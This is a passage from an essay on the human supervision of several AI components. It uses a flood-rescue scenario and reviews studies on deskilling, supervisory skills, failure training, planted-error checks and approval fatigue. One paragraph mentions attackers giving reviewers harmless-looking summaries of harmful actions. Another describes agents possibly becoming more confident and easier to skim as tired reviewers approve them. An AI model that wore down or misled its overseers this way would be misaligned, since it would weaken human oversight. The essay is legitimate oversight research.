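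Research on the sense of agency suggests the opposite. In a 2012 flight-simulation experiment by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, participants felt less in control as an autopilot moved through four increasing levels of automation. Their estimates of the time between action and effect also indicated a weaker sense of agency. A coordinator who ranks medicine above water might still feel responsible for where the boats go, because the ranking determines it, but the experiment did not test control through goals or priorities. In the *ParallelPilot* study, better planning and monitoring tools did not significantly increase developers' feeling of control.

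Cummings and colleagues provide the strongest reason for doubt. Their participants let software schedule the vehicles and stepped in when it needed help, yet they were distracted for almost half of the session. Without the routine work, they did not have enough to think about. The developers with five or six agents had the opposite problem. They were busy, but much of their work was answering questions, so they did not spend the whole day on strategy either.

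How engaging the role is may therefore depend on how often the coordinator has to make a real decision. Ranking medicine against rescue at midnight takes thought, but if the components then work without problems until three, the coordinator has no particular reason to reconsider the ranking. If they instead send 60 routine requests, the coordinator will be busy throughout and may have even less time to check whether the ranking is still right.

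## What happens to the supervisor's skills

Supervising AI components for months or years can change a person's skills. A search specialist who relies on the image detector for a year may become slower at finding people in raw footage. A new coordinator who uses the detector from the start may never learn to search footage. Both may gain skills that the old job didn't require, such as recognising from an odd boat assignment that the route planner has skipped a district.

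The term deskilling covers both losing a skill and failing to acquire it, but the two have different consequences. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a specialist whose skills have declined after a year with the detector can refresh them. A newcomer who never acquired those skills has to learn them for the first time, and may not realise they lack them.

### How practice affects different skills

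Manual skills, such as flying a drone by joystick, consist largely of movements that people have repeated until they need little thought. Like cycling, these skills tend to survive long breaks. Fault diagnosis is harder to keep up because a person has to know the current situation, remember how the system works, and recognise a problem that may look different each time. Reliable automation also gives people few chances to practise it. How well planning skills last depends on how much planning the supervisor still does. A coordinator practises setting priorities by ranking the districts every day, but not by accepting the planner's proposed order.

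| Skill | Example from the flood | Practice that supervision still gives | Practice that it takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Flying a drone by joystick | Occasional takeovers | Nearly all routine flying |
| Diagnostic | Working out why the old town has no footage | Investigating components' failures | Noticing small problems while doing the task |
| Planning | Choosing the order of the districts | Setting goals, limits and priorities | Working out details that show whether a goal is realistic |

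Automation can also change what a person practises. In the worked example of the image detector, a coordinator who checks its alarms sees more stranded people than one who searches without it, but no longer searches images the detector hasn't marked. After a year, the coordinator might be better at judging alarms and worse at searching.

### Loss among experienced pilots and doctors

Airline pilots have supervised automation longer than almost any other profession. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

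The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

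These results partly support Bainbridge's prediction that skills deteriorate without use, but they suggest that the loss of manual skills may be less of a concern than the loss of the ability to follow and diagnose the situation. This is a problem for supervisors, who need that ability more often than manual skills. A flood coordinator will rarely have to fly a drone but will often have to work out how far the search has progressed.

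Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged in supervising. However, better skills could also lead to closer attention, since pilots who find navigation easy may follow it more readily. The study also had no measurements of the pilots' skills from before they began to use automation, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

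Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did have earlier measurements. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

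The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the doctors had worked with AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

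A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed in the same months. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the aid. It includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI. The workload may therefore have grown, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

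Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those done without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such aids raise detection, so the rate should have risen if nothing but the aid had changed. Something else may have lowered detection in the second period, both with and without AI.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less intently when the marks are missing. That habit might disappear after a few days without the aid, whereas a lost skill would take longer to return. Following the same doctors through a longer period without AI would help to distinguish the two. Either one could harm a patient examined in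 those first few days, or someone on a roof when the detector fails.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Pilots and senior doctors learned their work before handing part of it over, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who were still learning. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request, while the others worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

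The engineers knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Those with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

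The quiz focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. The gap was largest for finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that resolving those errors helped them learn. If so, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some practice in recognising them.

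Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. The averages also hide large differences within the AI group. Using screen recordings, the researchers sorted participants into six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
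| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as participants without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But the groups are small, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Stronger programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts. The trial therefore shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that the people who delegated everything would have learned more by asking better questions.

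Of the six patterns, leaving all the coding to the assistant is the most like supervising an agent. The two people with the highest scores also let it write the code, and differed from those who only delegated mainly in what they asked afterwards. They took about four and a half minutes longer. A supervisor with one component could probably spare the time, but a supervisor with four may already have another result waiting.

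The quiz came directly after the task, so the trial does not show whether the gap would last. Nor does it show whether help from a colleague would have had the same effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a practice and contest website for competitive programming that does not enforce any restriction on AI. The study uses a signature in users' practice records that may reflect AI use. A stronger signature was associated with slower growth in skill among users outside the rosters of two elite competitions, but not among those on the rosters. Among newer users who reached ICPC, the university competition, a larger shift towards the signature was associated with better performance without AI.

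One explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice and others to add to it, and that competitions that forbid AI select the second kind. Practice records can't establish this, since the strongest programmers may improve however they practise. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the trial, and it means that two people can hand in equally good AI-assisted work but differ greatly in what they could do or check by themselves.

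### The paradox of supervision

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many described a shift from writing code to managing AI agents, and one estimated that reviewing and revising code now made up at least 70% of their work.

Many employees had become more versatile. Engineers who normally worked on servers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualisations. Employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. But producing something and judging it are different abilities. When one engineer's interface impressed the company's designers, the engineer told them that Claude had made it.

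Some engineers worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who hunts for an error by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but learns from them how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now had to ask AI.

Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervision, which requires the coding skills that may fade through relying on Claude. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely for it. A security engineer described Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind a talented junior might suggest, and said it took experience to see the danger.

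Others were relaxed about losing skills. One said they were certainly losing them but no longer needed them and could get them back. Another thought people who talked about getting rusty were assuming that programming would one day return to how it was before AI, which they did not expect. Programmers have given up skills before, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, when new languages automated that work.

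This comparison is reasonable for skills that nobody needs any more, but it works less well for checking. A programming language handles memory according to fixed rules, so few programmers need to inspect the result. An AI agent can misunderstand what someone wants. In 2025, most of the engineers said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. As models improve, the share that needs expert checking may shrink, but the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

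The study shows what these employees thought, but not whether their skills had changed. The survey was not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. More capable models have also appeared since. The trial by Shen and Tamkin at least suggests that the worry is justified for people who are learning something new. One senior engineer said they knew what a good answer looked like because they had learned the hard way, and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop that ability.

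### Fewer places to learn

Beginners may also find fewer entry-level jobs. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the study reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

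These figures are percentages, and the company tripled in size. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 among 100 people to 42 among 300. Promotions also lower the percentage of junior staff without anyone losing a job. The fall among new hires is harder to dismiss, though a company that becomes famous may find it easier to attract experienced people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November.

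There are signs of a similar change elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Layoffs were rare in these accounts, but companies were hiring fewer people. According to the interviewees, AI often brought the greatest benefit where a company had redesigned jobs around it. The companies were all Anthropic customers, so they don't represent employers in general.

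Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field and the ability to implement things. Hochstein connects this to junior hiring. Juniors mostly carry out well-defined tasks, which managers now think agents can do, but managers don't yet trust agents to have a senior engineer's judgement. Senior engineers start out as juniors, so if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors.

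Supervisors may need some knowledge of many subjects more than great depth in one. That would explain how managers can care less about expertise even though people who knew the subject succeeded more often in the study of Claude Code sessions, since most of the benefit there came from getting past the novice level. It is unclear whether people can acquire good judgement without having done the work. The interviews from 2025 suggest that they also have fewer colleagues to learn it from. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, though the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

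### What a supervisor has to be good at

"Judgement" is too vague to teach or test, so the supervisor's role has to be broken into more specific skills. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) made one of the more careful attempts to do this in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They studied crews of Patriot, a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. The Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences sponsored the work.

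The researchers define supervisory control in this setting as a person's capacity to understand how the mission, the system and the operators' roles fit together; set up the system to suit the mission; monitor and correctly interpret what it shows; respond appropriately; and adapt to new conditions. They derived six skills from the literature and Army experts: coordinating with the crew, making decisions, interpreting information, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system, and staying vigilant.

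They then interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. A score of 8 means most harmful.

| Problem | Average score | Possible equivalent in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 | Not knowing that wind can make the planner skip a district |
| Failing to combine critical information | 5.6 | Not connecting missing footage with missing boats |
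| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 | Not knowing that the health officer has a newer list of patients |
| Fixating on one piece of information | 4.8 | Studying one sighting while an urgent warning waits |
| Not knowing which mode the system is in | 4.3 | Forgetting that some messages go out unread |
| Trouble identifying aircraft from conflicting information | 3.8 | Two drones giving different evidence about a roof |
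| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 | Sending a boat because the detector raised an alarm |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 | Changing the components' settings while approving boats |

Understanding the system ranked highest because the other skills depend on it. An operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault affects the radar cannot tell when to doubt what it shows. The interviews suggest that people sometimes accept a wrong recommendation because they lack the knowledge to question it, not because they are careless. In the flood, the supervisor likewise needs some idea of how a component fails, such as how rain affects the detector, to judge its reliability.

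The low score for uncritical acceptance does not show that it is rare, because the rankings reflect soldiers' opinions about risk, not how often each problem occurs. Most soldiers said their training stressed the danger so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. But warrant officers, who specialise in the technical side of the system, were more concerned about uncritical acceptance than others were, and highly experienced soldiers warned that operators can rely on the system too much in other ways. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

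In the study, dividing attention means both staying vigilant and not fixating on one thing. Prioritising matters most when an operator takes on a second role, because even knowledgeable people can become overloaded if they prioritise badly. The soldiers also wanted operators to foresee the "third and fourth order effects" of the system's actions, such as boats going elsewhere because wind changed a drone's route.

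Breaking work into parts plays little role in the Patriot study, presumably because the system's functions are fixed. People who direct general AI agents have to do much more of it. The engineers Anthropic interviewed preferred to delegate tasks that were self-contained and easy to check, and one handed over part of a project only if it was separate enough from the rest. They typically began with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones as their trust grew. A coordinator similarly has to divide up a town, deciding which districts a component can search without affecting the others.

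### Whether people can learn to supervise

Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes to training. These include teaching why the system behaves as it does as well as which buttons to press, giving trainees an overall picture of the command structure early on, using team scenarios away from the equipment to practise thinking ahead, and training people in each other's roles before deployment. The Army should also measure supervisory skills directly, because evaluations often judge a crew by outcomes such as whether it destroyed the incoming missile, which a crew can achieve despite poor supervision.

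The researchers did not test any of these proposals, but they did interview soldiers about their experience. Some said that repeated exercises with many targets and interruptions had made them less likely to fixate. Worries about identifying aircraft and doing two jobs at once seemed to diminish with experience. Soldiers also said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often during deployments, when they had time and access to it. So people evidently learn the role, but it is unclear how much formal training contributes.

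The evidence is better for the skill of dividing attention. Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of Skill from a Computer Game Trainer to Flight*, gave Israeli Air Force cadets ten hours of training on a computer game chosen because it required players to control their attention under a heavy load. The cadets did better in later test flights than a matched group who had not played it. This suggests that people can learn to manage their attention and apply that skill to a different task, though flying one aircraft is very different from supervising four components.

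Feedback seems to help with checking. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing their earlier results, though some of that gain may come from getting used to the tasks. Supervisors often lack such feedback in real work. For example, if nobody searches the old town, the coordinator may never find out that the route planner's mistake mattered.

Vigilance seems the hardest skill to train. Patriot crews usually watch their screens for 12 to 24 hours at a time when deployed, but rarely for long periods during training. Experienced soldiers linked fading vigilance on long shifts with a growing tendency to rely on the system. A two-hour flood exercise full of emergencies would have the same shortcoming, because it gives no practice in staying alert through a quiet night.

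### From one aid to several components

Most of the evidence on skill loss and learning concerns a single AI aid. The cockpit study involved several automated functions, but they all served one aircraft. None of the studies measured people's skills before and after they supervised several different AI components.

Each component gives a separate reason to expect the coordinator's skills to fade. If the detector searches the footage, the coordinator gets less practice at searching, whatever the other three components do. Having four components probably makes this worse, though how much worse is a guess, because the coordinator has less time to look closely at any one task or ask how a component reached its result.

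Failing to acquire skills is likely to be a bigger problem than losing them. The pilots and doctors had mastered one job before automation took over part of it, whereas a flood coordinator will never have had most of the skills that the four components replace. The programming trial, though it lasted only about an hour, is therefore more relevant to the coordinator than the colonoscopy study. It suggests that a coordinator who only delegates will not learn much about image analysis.

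Supervision creates a new skill, tracing a fault from one component to another. Someone who has seen wind, missing footage and idle boats occur together several times may recognise the pattern at once, while a specialist who has only searched footage would not. Studies of a single aid can't show how quickly people learn this skill, or whether they keep it when the components rarely fail.

The number of components also affects whether the supervisor has colleagues who can do the work without AI. A doctor with one AI aid works beside others who can do the examination without it, but one coordinator with four components may have replaced four specialists. If the detector fails and the coordinator cannot search the footage, the flood service has to find someone who can, and it may have stopped hiring such people years earlier.

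## Measures that protect attention and skill

A flood service's coordinators need to practise searching footage while the detector works so that they can do it when the detector fails. That practice takes time away from supervising, as do breaks, exercises and most other ways of keeping people alert. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in experiments, and airlines have long had pilots practise flying manually, but many of the newer proposals for AI agents are untested.

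### Taking a task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor an automated task better after briefly doing it manually. Over three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, participants did the tracking and fuel tasks manually while watching an automated engine-status task for failures. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

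All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had one caught significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show why the manual period helped. If the change only made people more alert, another interruption might work as well. But if people improved because they learned how the engine readings behave, they needed to do the task itself.

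Participants had only one automated task to take back. A coordinator who took over each of four components' tasks for ten minutes in every 90 would spend 40 of those minutes on manual work. Taking back only the tasks that the coordinator monitors badly would take less time, but someone has to find out which ones those are. That is harder in a flood, where nobody knows which people the detector has missed, than in a simulation, where the researchers know when the automation has failed.

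Live footage is also poor practice material because few images show people. At nine seconds an image, the coordinator can search 66 images in ten minutes, and at the rate in the earlier example, only one or two would show anyone. The service could instead choose images from past floods that contain more people. Because it already knows the right answers, it could measure whether the coordinator still finds the people in them.

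### Practising with failures

Someone who has never seen a component fail may not look for failures, even after a warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the readings themselves, but each reading disappeared ten seconds after they clicked on it, and they had two other small tasks.

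All participants first practised finding and fixing faults without the aid and were told that it might fail. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Result | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
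| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

The people who had only heard the warning did almost as well by the second miss. They had learned the same lesson, but from a failure during the test instead of one in training. If a flood coordinator learns it on the job, that first failure could leave a family stranded on a roof.

The training did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis, which about 74% accepted, in nearly equal shares from both groups. Most of those who accepted it had checked too few readings, but a fifth had looked at everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. That fifth apparently had trouble interpreting what they saw, so more checking would not have helped them. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked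 diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend training people on the possible failures of every automated function. The detector, for example, can miss a person or label debris as one, and the allocator can omit a shelter or send it the wrong load. If each of the four components can fail by omission and by giving bad advice, there are eight kinds of failure, and training with two examples of each requires 16 examples. Failures that pass from one component to another, such as the skipped district, add to this total.

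An exercise that packs 16 failures into an afternoon could leave trainees thinking that the components fail constantly. Spreading the failures over several exercises would avoid this but would take longer to organise. How often people need a refresher is unknown, because the test took place on the same day as the training.

### Manual practice in aviation

Airlines have the longest experience of keeping people in practice at work that automation normally does. In the United States, the federal regulation *§ 121.423 Pilots*, published online in the eCFR, requires airlines to train pilots in a full flight simulator on manoeuvres that include slow flight, a loss of reliable airspeed readings, and an instrument departure and arrival, all under manual control. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots do this training when they first qualify, change aircraft type or move up to a more senior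 position, and again in recurrent training.

In its guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to practise on ordinary flights by occasionally flying whole departures and arrivals manually, and perhaps entire flights. Pilots can also switch off only some of the automation, such as by flying by hand while the automatic throttle controls the engines.

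The captain decides when to do this, based on the weather, the traffic, the crew's condition and anything else that affects workload. The FAA advises against blanket rules and quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that performing them may not reveal their true skill, and suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without guidance from air traffic control.

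The guidance draws on studies of accidents and incidents in which poor control of the flight path played a part. These studies can identify a weakness, but they don't measure how much practice would correct it. The FAA notes that, in the reports, errors in manual flying during abnormal events are related to weak cognitive skills. This fits the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, and it suggests that flood coordinators should practise diagnosis as well as flying.

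In an airliner, one pilot can fly by hand while the other monitors the flight and handles the radio. A flood coordinator who works alone has to leave three components unwatched to practise the work of the fourth.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who oversees an agent has to judge its actions as an expert, keep track of a long plan and foresee side effects. But the agent does the work that builds and maintains those abilities, so the person has fewer chances to look for evidence or compare explanations. As people's judgement gets worse, they rely more on whether an answer sounds fluent or a plan looks tidy.

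Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Developers often train or evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, making careful judgement even harder.

The first part of the argument has more support, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI or automation to do a task. For example, one cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising four components. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people lose practice when AI does their work. It is less clear whether overseeing does further damage, because a supervisor who investigates failures also learns from them.

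The paper's proposals divide into changes to the software, which developers would have to make, and changes to working conditions, which fall to employers. These are some of them, applied to the flood:

| Measure | Who introduces it | In the flood | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a decision before seeing the agent's | Developer | Rank the districts, then open the planner's proposal | A few minutes for each plan |
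| Answer a question before a risky approval | Developer | Name the assumption behind an evacuation order | Delay, and answers that become routine |
| Review related actions together | Developer | Read an hour's routine crew updates as a batch | Errors stand until the review |
| Work without AI regularly | Employer | Search old footage by hand | Time away from the components |
| Train people to notice their own fatigue | Employer | Ask for relief after rereading the same alert | Depends on a tired person's judgement |
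| Rotate people between tasks | Employer | Swap supervision for unassisted work | More handovers |
| Separate approval from the benefit of approving | Employer | Don't judge whoever approves boats by the number of deliveries | More staff |

Mitchell and colleagues also want interfaces that help people regain awareness during and after an agent's work. For the coordinator, the interface could list what has changed in each district since they last looked.

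They mark two of their proposals as new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. They support the rest with research from fields such as cognitive science and interface design. This research gives the measures a basis, but the citations usually don't show that anyone has tested them on people who supervise several agents.

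A scheduled break helps even a supervisor who is too tired to notice that they need one, whereas a question on the screen relies on judgement that fatigue has weakened. Planted errors, which are known mistakes that the service hides among a component's results to see whether the supervisor catches them, also don't depend on supervisors noticing their own fatigue. They could give supervisors feedback that they rarely get from real work, as long as the software prevents a real boat from being sent to a planted sighting.

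A service would need a rule for responding to the results. Suppose an alert coordinator catches 90% of planted errors, a tired one catches 60%, and each shift contains five. If a single miss triggers relief, an alert coordinator has a 41% chance of being relieved unnecessarily. If it takes two misses, that chance falls to 8%, while a tired coordinator still has a 66% chance of being relieved. With so few planted errors, no rule can relieve every tired coordinator without also relieving many alert ones.

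This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People who know that the software times their reviews may simply leave the window open longer. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike the friction that makes them rely less on AI.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't show that it will fail. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did get better at finding hidden errors after seeing their results.

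According to the second view, better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, which are in short supply, and that explanations can be wrong. No interface can make up for a shift that is too long. This reply is convincing. In the Microsoft experiment with green ticks, for example, a clearer display left people more confident in their mistakes.

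Mitchell and colleagues argue against the third view, that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated such agents, regulations currently require oversight, and agents serving people with conflicting needs will still fail some of them. They add that training on human preferences cannot guarantee good oversight if people prefer agreeable answers. Even if an allocator were perfectly aligned, someone would have to be accountable for ranking medicine below rescue.

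### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

A service can also protect reviewers' attention by asking them to review fewer actions. In its response to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. In their responses, Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

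Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives four reasons for an agent to stop and ask, which translate easily to the flood:

| Reason to ask | Example |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Sending a boat into fast water |
| An action nobody can undo | Publishing an evacuation order |
| Unusual behaviour | The allocator reassigns three boats within a minute |
| A boundary the user has set | A flight within 500 metres of the hospital helipad |

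Some products already offer more than a choice between approving and rejecting an action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can let the reviewer change the details of an action, so the coordinator could add insulin to a boat's load instead of rejecting the trip and waiting for another proposal. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together, which would reduce the number that need approval.

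Agreement among several companies is weak evidence that selective approval works, since they all benefit from agents that interrupt their customers less. Turan's simulation supports the idea only if the software can identify which actions are dangerous. An agent that requests approval when it is uncertain must also be able to detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic's usage data are mildly encouraging on this point, because its agents stopped to check with users more often as tasks became more complex.

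Even a perfect filter would not show the coordinator that the planner had skipped the old town because of wind. Approval rules apply only to actions that a component proposes, and the planner proposes nothing for a district it skips. The coordinator would need a separate alert for any district that nobody has searched by a certain time.

A common next step is to relax the rules for a component as it proves reliable. The detector's reliability record would have to come from weather similar to that in which it will run under the relaxed rules. Because steady reliability leads busy people to stop checking, a component under looser rules may need more planted errors than before.

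### A shift plan for the flood

Suppose two coordinators, Ada and Ben, work from 22:00 to 06:00. Both have trained with failures of all four components. The detector can redirect drones without approval and needs it only for boats, which cuts the attention it needs each time from two minutes to one. The four components then take up 75% of one person's time instead of 88%.

In each quiet hour, Ada and Ben each spend 25 minutes away from supervision: ten doing one component's task by hand, ten on a break, and five writing down what they think is happening in each district before comparing their notes with the display.

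| Minutes | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Searches old and new images by hand | Supervises all four components |
| 10–20 | Supervises all four components | Takes a break |
| 20–30 | Takes a break | Supervises all four components |
| 30–40 | Supervises all four components | Plans a drone route by hand |
| 40–45 | Writes down and checks her picture of the town | Supervises all four components |
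| 45–50 | Supervises all four components | Writes down and checks his picture of the town |
| 50–60 | Supervises the planner and detector | Supervises the allocator and drafter |

Each coordinator does one task manually and switches to another every hour, practising all four in four hours. Each also receives five planted errors over the shift, and a relief coordinator is called in after two misses. One coordinator is always responsible for unsearched districts, and the coordinators say aloud when that responsibility changes hands.

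The ten-minute period of manual work comes from the engine experiment, but nobody has tested it once an hour or with four components. Ada and Ben should be able to postpone practice when the workload rises, as the FAA's advice on quotas suggests. If the rain returns at five, they stop the manual work and the planted errors and call in a third person so they can keep their breaks.

The plan is expensive. Its effect on staffing follows from the attention that the components need in an hour:

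| Arrangement | Minutes available to supervise | Minutes needed | Share of that time spent busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no protected time, detector asks about everything | 60 | 53 | 88% |
| One person, no protected time, detector asks only about boats | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| One person, 25 protected minutes, detector asks only about boats | 35 | 45 | Impossible |
| Two people, 25 protected minutes each, detector asks about everything | 70 | 53 | 76% |
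| Two people, 25 protected minutes each, detector asks only about boats | 70 | 45 | 64% |

Only the last arrangement keeps supervisors busy, on average, for less than 70% of the time, the level at which performance suffered in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Even in that arrangement, whoever supervises alone is busy 75% of the time, though for no more than ten minutes in a row.

Protecting Ada and Ben thus cuts the number of components per person from four to two. An employer that wants to maximise that number will see the second coordinator as waste, especially after a night when nothing fails. The loss of output is smaller where people are already overloaded. In the earlier queueing example, going from eight route planners to five would reduce output by less than one planner's work. The flood service has no such surplus, because one person has time each hour for all four components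 if that person never practises or rests.
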